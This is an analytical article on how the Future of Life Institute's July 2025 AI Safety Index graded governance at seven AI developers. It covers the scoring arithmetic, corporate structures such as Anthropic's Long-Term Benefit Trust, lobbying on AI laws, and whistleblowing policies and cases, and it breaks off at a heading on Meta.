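# How the July 2025 AI Safety Index graded governance at seven AI developers

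## What did the governance grades measure, and how were they made?

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published it since December 2024. For each edition, FLI's staff collect evidence about the companies' safety practices, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades in six domains. The second edition appeared on 17 July 2025. Most of its domains cover AI models and how their risks are handled, while Governance & Accountability covers the company's legal structure, its treatment of staff who raise concerns, and its lobbying.

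FLI was founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff and wants governments to regulate AI. Its press release for the July edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), quotes FLI's president, MIT professor Max Tegmark, as concluding that self-regulation does not work and that "the only solution is legally binding safety standards". FLI intends the grades to pressure companies as well as inform the public.

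The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), covers seven developers. Five are Western: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta (which owns Facebook) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). Two are Chinese: DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (later renamed Z.ai). FLI chose them for their best models' performance on public benchmarks, so it left out Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build human-level AI but had released no model. DeepSeek was the only company new to the index, added for its advances in training models efficiently and its growing influence on AI in China.

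The governance results, with each company's overall result beside them, were as follows.

| Company | Governance grade | Governance score | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | 3.7 | C+ | 2.64 |
| xAI | C- | 1.85 | D | 1.23 |
| OpenAI | C- | 1.7 | C | 2.10 |
| Zhipu AI | D+ | 1.35 | F | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | D+ | 1.35 | F | 0.37 |
| Google DeepMind | D | 1.0 | C- | 1.76 |
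| Meta | D- | 0.85 | D | 1.06 |

Anthropic's governance score is exactly twice the runner-up's. The other companies rank quite differently in governance than they do overall. Google DeepMind came third overall but sixth in governance, behind two Chinese companies that received failing grades overall.

### The five indicators and the scale

FLI's staff grouped the evidence in each domain under headings they call indicators. The governance domain has five indicators. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade for each domain, rather than one for each indicator.

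For "Lobbying on AI Safety Regulations", the staff recorded how each company had tried to influence the law, directly through public statements and consultation responses or indirectly through trade associations. They looked at the European Union's AI Act, safety bills in American states, and preemption, meaning a federal law that would block states from making their own AI laws. "Company Structure & Mandate" concerns whether a company's legal form, ownership and directors' duties allow it to put safety before profit when the two conflict. The staff looked for binding arrangements, such as benefit corporation status, which requires a for-profit company's directors to weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

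The other three indicators cover whistleblowing. "Whistleblowing Policy Transparency" covers how much of a company's rules on reporting danger or wrongdoing outsiders can read. For "Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis", FLI's staff rated those rules from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, mostly taken from international standards. "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record" covers what has happened in practice to people who spoke up, including dismissals, resignations over safety and contracts that forbid criticism of the company. Evidence from the previous 24 months counts twice as much as older evidence under this indicator's guidance, to reward companies that reform.

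Reviewers then had to give a letter grade based on all this, and FLI gave them a one-line description of each letter. An A means "Exemplary accountability ensures safety-focused decision-making at all levels". A C means moderate accountability "with gaps affecting safety decision-making", a D means accountability weak enough to hinder those decisions, and an F means "No meaningful accountability". Reviewers could also add a plus or a minus, but the scale doesn't define these, so they had to decide for themselves how a C- differed from a D+.

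Reviewers grade each company against the descriptions, not against its rivals. But the descriptions concern how a company makes decisions, while the grading sheets consist mostly of policies, corporate filings, public letters and press reports, so reviewers had to infer the decision-making from these documents. They also had no rule for grading a company about which the staff had found almost nothing, as happened with DeepSeek on lobbying and whistleblowing. One reviewer could reasonably give an F for an empty row, while another could decline to assume the worst.

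### From evidence to grade

The staff gathered evidence from 24 March to 24 June 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, they preferred companies' own documents and used journalism to uncover practices that companies had not volunteered. OAISIS, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, helped research the whistleblowing policies. Several links in the governance sheets contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, so the staff probably used ChatGPT to find some of the articles.

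FLI surveyed the companies to try to fill gaps left by public documents. It emailed 34 questions on 28 May, nearly half of them about whistleblowing, and gave the companies until 17 June to reply. Three of the seven companies answered. The questionnaire for the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), had 85 questions.

On 24 June the staff sent the grading sheets and survey answers to six reviewers, who had until 9 July to return their grades. Four are professors who work on AI: Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Jessica Newman directs the AI Security Initiative, a policy research programme at Berkeley. Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. According to the Future of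 Life Institute's two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute selected the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and they volunteered their time.

The panel had changed little since December 2024. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, stepped back for lack of time, and Hadfield-Menell replaced him. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, paused her work on the Index because of a family emergency, which reduced the panel from seven members to six.

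FLI set no weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided how much each should count, and that choice can change a grade considerably. Suppose two reviewers agree that a hypothetical company deserves an A for its structure, a C for its lobbying and a D on each of the three whistleblowing indicators. If one reviewer counts all five indicators equally, the average is 1.8, a C-. If the other treats whistleblowing as a single topic, equal to each of the other two, the average is 2.33, a C+.

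In another domain of the July edition, the panel worked from an analysis by SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management and had already rated the companies' safety frameworks. The panel's scores still differ from SaferAI's, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) attributes the difference to the panel's weighting. For governance, FLI reports only that the reviewers treated lobbying as a significant factor. It is unknown how much weight they gave it or whether they agreed about it.

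The rest is arithmetic. FLI converted each letter to a number on the scale that American universities use for grade averages, where an A is 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F, with 4.3 for an A+. A company's domain score is the average of its reviewers' grades in that domain, and its overall score is the plain average of its six domain scores. Anthropic's came out like this:

| Domain | Anthropic's score |
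|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.5 |
| Current Harms | 2.8 |
| Safety Frameworks | 2.15 |
| Existential Safety | 1.0 |
| Governance & Accountability | 3.7 |
| Information Sharing | 3.7 |
| **Average (15.85 ÷ 6)** | **2.64** |

In the published scores, each company gets the highest letter grade whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.64, for example, received a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). In the governance column, OpenAI's 1.7 and xAI's 1.85 therefore both appear as C-, although OpenAI only just reaches that grade and xAI is halfway to a C.

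Governance makes up a sixth of the overall score, but it accounts for more than half of the gap between the top two companies. Anthropic beat OpenAI by 2.0 points in governance, which contributes 0.33 points to an overall gap of about 0.55. The overall score is also a plain average of domains with different grading standards. In Existential Safety, which covers controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, an A requires "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophe. No governance grade description is nearly as demanding, so part of the difference between Anthropic's 3.7 in governance and its 1.0 in Existential Safety comes from the stricter standard.

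### How many people graded governance?

The panel had six reviewers, but not all of them graded every domain, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) assigned them to domains that matched their expertise. FLI does not say how many graded governance, but in the December 2024 edition it stated that at least four reviewers had graded every section.

The published scores limit how many reviewers could have graded governance. Every letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths (3.7, 2.0, 1.3), so the grades of any group of reviewers also add up to a whole number of tenths. xAI averaged 1.85, which two reviewers could produce with a C and a C-, for a total of 3.7. Three reviewers would need a total of 5.55, which is impossible, and the nearest averages they could produce are 1.83 and 1.87. Five would need 9.25, which is impossible for the same reason. Four reviewers (7.4) or six (11.1) could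 produce the average. If every governance reviewer graded every company, there were therefore two, four or six reviewers.

Two reviewers could have produced all seven governance scores. Two A- grades average to Anthropic's 3.7, a C- and a D to the 1.35 of Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, and a D and a D- to Meta's 0.85. There is also weak evidence against a larger group. Four reviewers' grades can easily average to something like 1.825 or 1.375, which would show in the second decimal place, and none of the seven scores has such an ending. Seven scores are too few to settle the matter, though. These inferences rely on rounded figures and fail if some reviewers skipped some companies.

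The same test gives a different result for Existential Safety, where the scores include 0.67, 0.77 and 0.23. Three or six reviewers could have produced those scores, but not two or four. So unless the full panel graded both domains, each domain had a different number of reviewers.

The number of reviewers affects how much one person's opinion can move a grade. Neighbouring letter grades are mostly 0.3 or 0.4 points apart. With two reviewers, a one-step change by one of them shifts the domain score by 0.15 or 0.2, and the gap between xAI and OpenAI is only 0.15. With six reviewers, the same change shifts the score by 0.05 to 0.07. Anthropic would keep its lead in either case, but the order of the companies in the middle of the table might change.

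People outside FLI also can't see how far the reviewers agreed, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives candour as the reason, which is reasonable, since professors may hesitate to fail a company by name. But very different verdicts can produce the same average. If two reviewers gave xAI a C and a C-, the average would be 1.85, the same as if they gave it an A- and an F. FLI kept both the confidentiality and the discretionary weights in the December 2025 edition, which had eight reviewers (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025), and in the July 2026 edition, which had seven (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

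### The limits FLI acknowledges

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several weaknesses in its method. The method relies mainly on public information, and companies decide what to make public, so poor disclosure and poor practice are hard to tell apart. Within governance, this problem is greatest for whistleblowing. A company with excellent internal rules that it has neither published nor described in the survey looks the same on the grading sheet as a company with no rules. The staff gave 0 points for policy quality wherever they had no information.

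FLI also could not verify what companies told it and had to assume official statements were true. It concedes that the freedom to weight indicators "may introduce inconsistencies" and that six people cannot cover every relevant field. It also concedes that a method based on documents may undervalue safety culture, which leaves few documents. It asks readers to treat the Index as one input among many.

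FLI's last caveat is that its method is "rather Western-centric," which matters for the two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The method rewards self-governance and openness, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. FLI adds that China already regulates generative AI, so companies there have less reason to regulate themselves. Language barriers may also have hidden some evidence. For example, every law and bill on the sheet for the lobbying indicator is European or American, and the staff found no public record of either company taking a position on any of them.

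## Why did company structure and lobbying set Anthropic apart?

Reviewers praised Anthropic for both its legal structure and its positions on AI legislation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they liked its benefit corporation status, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, its partial endorsement of the Californian safety bill SB 1047, and its opposition to preemption. No other company did well on both counts. OpenAI had an unusual structure but had lobbied against safety laws. Google DeepMind and Meta had also lobbied against safety laws, and had ordinary corporate structures.

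### What a benefit corporation's directors must do

In an ordinary American corporation, only the shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, which pushes directors to put the shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors have a broader duty. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit written into its charter. That benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

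The duty leaves directors to decide how much each interest counts. They could hold back a profitable model they thought dangerous, and shareholders would struggle to prove this broke the law. They could also release the model and say they had weighed the danger. The public couldn't sue them in either case. When Anthropic announced its Trust in 2023, it acknowledged that the benefit corporation form allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it.

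### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Trust so that people other than investors would choose some of its directors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that have almost no financial value but let it elect and remove directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), the Trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. In its sheet for the panel, FLI described that majority as still to come.

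The Trust has five seats. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five:

- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
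- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, had joined the Trust in 2025, when Shah chaired it. It later announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has a background in law and international affairs.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, also describe its limits. Trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before they appoint a new trustee. The company can refuse some of the trustees' requests for information, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. Most importantly, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and the required majority rises as the Trust gains power.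 Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Morley and colleagues' account gives the percentage, so readers can't tell from them whether a few large investors could together override the trustees. Anthropic still hadn't published the trust agreement in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

FLI's staff put the failsafe on the grading sheet, so reviewers knew about it when they graded Anthropic. The sheet contains no example of the Trust changing a decision at the company, so reviewers were praising a design that had not yet been publicly tested.

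### OpenAI's nonprofit control

A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business, and in November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make its decision last.

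In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of its for-profit arm. The for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns, would become a Delaware public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would exchange its control for shares to fund separate charitable work. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, arguing that the plan would take away these officials' power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all, although the for-profit arm would still become a benefit corporation.

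Reviewers nevertheless judged that OpenAI's planned move away from its original structure weakened its commitment to its mission. By then OpenAI had dropped the most contested part of the plan, but the criticism still had some basis. Becoming a benefit corporation counted against OpenAI, even though the same status counted in Anthropic's favour, because OpenAI started from a stricter arrangement. Its for-profit arm was legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission, whereas a benefit corporation's directors only have to balance their mission against other interests.

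### xAI's lapsed status

xAI may have received credit for a status that it no longer had. The panel noted that xAI was registered as a benefit corporation, but added that the company hadn't shown how this improved its safety governance. xAI did register as one in Nevada in 2023. The Decoder reported at the time that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report. However, CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada state records, that xAI had ended this status by May 2024, more than a year before the panel graded it.

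Fortune (2025) also missed the change, still listing xAI as a public benefit corporation that May. But FLI's staff cited a news report about the original registration, a 2014 notice from Nevada's secretary of state and a web article about the versions of xAI's chatbot, rather than a current company filing.

The mistake could have changed xAI's grade. xAI scored 1.85, only 0.15 above the minimum for a C-. If the supposed status added more than 0.15, xAI should have received a D+ and ranked behind OpenAI. The panel's scepticism suggests that reviewers gave the status little credit, but FLI published no separate grade for structure to confirm this.

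The other four companies had no special arrangement to assess. Google DeepMind is part of Google, a listed for-profit company, and Meta is also listed. For DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the staff wrote only "For-profit company".

### How the two unusual structures have changed

OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new corporation and owns a stake in it worth $130 billion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI converts to public benefit corporation, clearing way for future IPO* (2025).

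Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus gives the Trust the power to elect a majority of the board. Before the listing, loops found that the Trust had four of the seven seats but one of its four was vacant. Trust-elected directors therefore filled only half the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The prospectus also gives Anthropic's seven co-founders, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust's power over Anthropic's management depends partly on that management's consent.

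### What the companies did about AI laws

For the lobbying indicator, FLI's staff looked at four measures:

- **The EU AI Act**, in force since August 2024, sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI and separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models.
- **SB 1047** would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024.
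- **The RAISE Act** would require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to New York State. The state's legislature passed it in June 2025, shortly before the panel began grading.
- **Preemption** was part of President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" in 2025. The proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

The table below shows the positions that the Future of Life Institute recorded.

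| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | RAISE Act | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing found | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Nothing listed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Sought weaker rules | Opposed | Nothing listed | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Sought weaker rules | Opposed | Trade groups opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Sought weaker rules | Opposed | Trade groups opposed | Supported |
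| xAI | Nothing found | Elon Musk supported | Nothing listed | Nothing found |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Zhipu AI | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |

In Europe, OpenAI and Google argued that the strictest duties should apply to specific uses of a model rather than the general-purpose model. Where to place those duties is a legitimate question, but this approach would also have spared the two companies most of the compliance work. OpenAI also pushed to delay transparency requirements and limit its liability. Meta wanted exemptions for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

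OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. OpenAI warned that the bill would harm national security by driving advanced research abroad, while Google and Meta said they preferred an approach aligned with federal policy. All three supported preemption the following year. Their case for a single national framework was weaker because Congress was not about to pass one, and the proposed ban on state laws included no federal safety rules to replace them.

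The evidence on the RAISE Act is weaker because it concerns trade associations. Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Meta belongs, both asked New York's governor to veto the bill. FLI's staff linked Google DeepMind to both groups. The AI Alliance, another group affiliated with Meta, also wrote to state leaders opposing the bill. These letters are relevant because companies fund such groups partly to lobby for them, but a group's position doesn't prove that every member agrees with it. FLI's summary blurs this distinction by stating that reviewers lowered the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against laws including the RAISE Act. The grading sheet, however, lists no action on that bill by OpenAI or by any group acting for it.

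Google DeepMind's D for governance partly reflects the conduct of its parent company, Google, which did much of the lobbying. FLI advised DeepMind to improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is less flattering than the phrase "partial endorsement" suggests. The company first objected to the bill and obtained changes that softened it. TechCrunch reported that under the amended version, California's attorney general could no longer sue a developer for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". FLI's staff recorded both steps, and the panel still counted the episode in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic's record on preemption was clearer. Amodei argued publicly that states should keep the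 power to set safety standards, and the company lobbied against the federal proposal.

xAI's lobbying record consisted of one post on X, the social network that Musk owns. He called SB 1047 "a tough call" and said that California should probably pass it. The panel acknowledged this support, although a single post is much thinner evidence than Anthropic's letters and lobbying.

OpenAI, the only other company with such an unusual structure, finished two points behind Anthropic, partly because the panel gave significant weight to lobbying. Its past treatment of departing staff also counted against the company.

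### Why did DeepSeek and Zhipu AI beat Google DeepMind and Meta?

DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each scored 1.35, a D+, although their grading sheets were almost empty. The staff found no lobbying record, no published whistleblowing policy and no special corporate structure at either company. Both still outscored Google DeepMind (1.0) and Meta (0.85), and governance was their best domain. It supplied about 61% of DeepSeek's points across the six domains and 36% of Zhipu AI's.

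The most likely explanation is that a bad record lowered a company's grade more than saying nothing did. Google, Meta and the two Chinese companies all have an ordinary for-profit form, so structure can't explain the difference. Google and Meta had published parts of their whistleblowing rules, which should have helped them. But their lobbying and past cases of alleged retaliation against staff counted against them, and the index listed neither for the two Chinese companies.

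Reviewers may instead have hesitated to give the Chinese companies an F for missing policies because of FLI's caveat about China's existing regulation and different corporate norms. But they gave both companies an F in the Safety Frameworks domain for not having published a comparable framework. FLI also presents the caveat as a reason the Chinese companies' scores might be too low, so it doesn't justify ranking them above Google DeepMind. FLI gives no reasons for either company's D+ in its summary of the governance grades.

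Under either explanation, the D+ reveals little about how DeepSeek and Zhipu AI make decisions. It also creates a poor incentive, because a company that discloses its policies and argues openly about legislation gives reviewers more to criticise than one that does neither.

### Did the panel reward companies for agreeing with it?

A company could object that the lobbying indicator measures agreement with FLI rather than good governance. FLI says the indicator can show which companies are active in "raising the bar for sensible protections", but a reviewer who marks down a company for opposing SB 1047 has to believe that the bill was worth passing, and informed people disagreed about that. Newsom vetoed it partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people use them.

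The people behind the grades had also taken positions on AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported SB 1047, and the reviewer Stuart Russell signed a public letter in favour of it. Encode, the group led by another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, was an official co-sponsor of the bill and also backed the RAISE Act. Both FLI and Encode opposed the 2025 attempt at preemption. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, complained in the press release for the index's December 2025 edition that American AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards".

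Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, and FLI has listed him among its outside advisers. His company, xAI, came second in governance, helped by his support for a bill that FLI also supported. The scores show little sign of general favouritism, though, since xAI got 0 in Risk Assessment and 0.23 in Existential Safety.

As safeguards against bias, FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, had them grade against absolute standards, and published the evidence with links to its sources. The selection of reviewers is a weak safeguard here because FLI doesn't define a conflict of interest and evidently didn't count campaigning for a bill as one. Absolute standards don't determine which laws a responsible company should support. Publishing the evidence helps more, because a reader who thinks SB 1047 was a bad bill can see what each company did about it and discount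 that part of the record. But the reader can't recalculate the grade, because FLI published no separate score for lobbying.

The indicator is also somewhat useful to people who disliked these bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta sought weaker rules in Europe, opposed binding rules in California and then supported a federal ban on state rules. Any one of these positions could be a response to a flaw in a particular law, but together they suggest that the companies prefer to set their own limits, which is relevant to whether anyone else can hold them accountable.

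The objection therefore applies more to the size of Anthropic's lead than to the decision to examine lobbying. It would matter most if Revanur or Russell had graded governance, since they would then have been judging companies that had opposed a bill they supported. FLI doesn't reveal who graded the domain, and there may have been as few as two graders. Publishing their names, or a second set of scores that left out lobbying, would let readers judge how much the panel's politics affected the result.

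## What did the Index find about whistleblowing?

The three whistleblowing indicators matter because staff may be the first to notice that a model is dangerous or that their employer has misled a regulator. Anthropic had the highest governance grade and Meta the lowest, but Anthropic did no better than Meta on the transparency or quality of its whistleblowing policy. The two companies had very different records of dealing with people who spoke up.

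### How much of each policy could outsiders read?

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used three tiers for transparency: none, parts of the policy public, and the full policy public. A company with a full public policy could earn further credit by publishing the internal documents it refers to, or by publishing how many reports it receives and what it does about them. Large companies in other industries already do some of this. According to FLI, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are among those with high transparency.

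Only OpenAI had published a full policy, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records. Three companies had published fragments:

- **Anthropic** had made a commitment in its safety framework and commented on its progress in a blog post.
- **Google DeepMind** relied on the code of conduct of Google's parent company, Alphabet.
- **Meta** had a code of conduct that mentioned its policy, a public reporting line and a full harassment policy.

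DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published no whistleblowing policy, and Zhipu AI skipped the whistleblowing part of the company survey. xAI hadn't published its policy either, but described it in the survey. FLI gave it no tier. xAI said it didn't publish the policy because it applies only to xAI's own employees, but that reason would excuse almost any company from publishing.

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy dates from October 2024, five months after the press exposed the company's restrictive exit agreements. FLI's executive summary refers to "the policy's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses", but those clauses were in the exit agreements.

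The three-page policy that OpenAI (2024) published lets staff report a concern to their manager, to the human resources or legal teams, or anonymously through a hotline. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith, even if the concern proves unfounded, and allows staff to go to government agencies. But the policy sets no deadlines and doesn't specify which concerns reach the board's audit committee.

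Publication also lets outsiders check what a company claims about its policy. In the survey, OpenAI said that its policy explicitly covers credible safety concerns even when they may not involve breaking a specific rule. But the AI safety entry in the published policy mentions only violations of laws, regulations or company policies, and it sends concerns about launches or research plans to the teams responsible for them. An employee who thought a legal product launch was too dangerous might therefore have to complain to the people planning it. Nobody outside xAI could check its answers in the same way.

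### How did FLI score the quality of the policies?

FLI's staff scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups. They took most of the items from guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce, the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, and ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems. They added four items on AI safety, such as protection for staff who report that their company has deceived outside evaluators.

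The staff also scored ISO 37002 itself as a benchmark. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives these averages:

| Group (number of items) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind | ISO 37002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage (8) | 6.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
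| Investigations (5) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Oversight of the system (5) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| AI safety (4) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | Not scored |
| **Overall** | **3.56** | **2.44** | **2.44** | **2.32** | **1.54** | **8.35** |

DeepSeek and Zhipu AI scored 0 in every group. All seven companies scored 0 on seven items, including protection for people who go to the media as a last resort, a right to appeal the outcome of an investigation, and feedback within three months.

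The overall score is the average of the five group averages. For Anthropic, that is (2.6 + 1.3 + 0.8 + 3.0 + 4.5) ÷ 5 = 2.44. Meta's group averages have the same total, so it also scores 2.44.

The tie between Anthropic and Meta depends on giving each group of items the same weight, whatever its size. An AI safety item counts twice as much as a reporting channels item, because there are four AI safety items and eight on reporting channels. If every item counted equally, Meta would average 2.83 and Anthropic 2.31. The benchmark's 8.35 excludes AI safety. On the four groups it covers, Meta averages about 3.05 and Anthropic about 1.9, only slightly more than Google DeepMind's 1.8. Anthropic ties with Meta because it promised protections specific to AI, although Meta had the better general system on paper.

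#### An error in the table

One row of the table, on prohibited forms of retaliation (item 2.3), contains an obvious mistake. It gives Zhipu AI 4 points, although Zhipu AI disclosed nothing, and gives the ISO benchmark 0. It also doesn't match the group averages. The likely cause is an extra "2" that pushed the later scores one column to the right and the benchmark's score off the end:

| | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Google DeepMind | Meta | OpenAI | xAI | Zhipu AI | ISO 37002 |
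|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Probably intended | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

The corrected row reproduces every published group average. For example, OpenAI's seven scores in the group then add up to 28, which gives the published average of 4.0. The corrected row also matches the survey answers, in which OpenAI listed seven prohibited forms of retaliation and xAI listed five. The mistake seems to affect only the printed row, not the overall scores, although reviewers who looked up that item would have seen the wrong numbers.

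#### What does a low score mean?

Because missing information also scored 0, a low score doesn't always mean a weak policy. For example, Anthropic scored 0 on whether an outside company runs its reporting channel, although an Anthropic employee had written online that the company's internal policy linked to an anonymous reporting platform run by a third party. Anthropic didn't submit a survey response, where it could have included this.

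xAI's score shows how much the survey could help. Its policy has serious weaknesses by its own account: it protects only current employees, doesn't provide for anonymous reporting, and requires management's approval before an investigation can start. But xAI also said that its policy covers misleading statements about AI capabilities and that its contracts contain no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. FLI, which could not verify these answers, gave xAI 10 points on each of the matching items. xAI consequently had the highest average for AI safety, with a policy that no outsider could read.

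Some scores are debatable even where the evidence was public. OpenAI's policy bans retaliation against people who take part in an investigation, but OpenAI scored 0 for protecting employees who investigate or support reports. OpenAI and Meta run their hotlines on the same outside provider's website, but OpenAI scored 3 for using an outside provider and Meta scored 0. Giving Meta the same 3 points would break its tie with Anthropic.

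Google DeepMind's low score has some outside support. *AI Companies*, a web page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. The page also warns that a published policy can still be bad, and that a good one can fail if managers ignore it.

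### What happened to people who spoke up?

For the track record indicator, FLI's ideal company would have no credible case of retaliation in the past two years and an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff said they could raise safety concerns without fear. The grading sheet contains no such survey for any company and consists mostly of news reports about disputes, resignations and restrictive contracts.

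#### OpenAI

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the reporting quoted in Willison (2024), it barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was likely worth millions of dollars.

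OpenAI removed the clauses and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. Sam Altman apologised, although leaked documents later showed he had approved the wording. OpenAI also emailed some former employees to release them from the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online appeal to former staff, noted that few had publicly confirmed their release, so the emails probably hadn't gone to everyone.

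Two months after the Vox report, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts illegally stopped staff from alerting regulators. FLI listed the complaint as pending. The sheet also covers several resignations over safety and the dismissal of researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He says OpenAI fired him for sending board members a memo about security gaps, while OpenAI says he leaked confidential information.

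#### Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in 2020 after objecting to Google's demand that she retract a paper on the risks of large language models. Google says she resigned, while Gebru says Google fired her. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition in protest. Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, the following year. Mitchell had used software to archive emails about Gebru's case, and Google accused her of taking thousands of files in breach of its security rules.

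In March 2022 Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager who had challenged a Google paper about using AI to design computer chips. He sued, claiming that Google had fired him for refusing to help misrepresent its technology. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Google had told the New York Times that Chatterjee was "terminated with cause". In court, Google argued that the matter was a scientific disagreement.

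A California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the case in July 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The judge found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim of retaliation, but did not rule on whether Google had retaliated. FLI described the case as ongoing. AIWI reports that Google settled a case, probably this one, over alleged wrongful dismissal for speaking up about research misconduct.

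#### Meta

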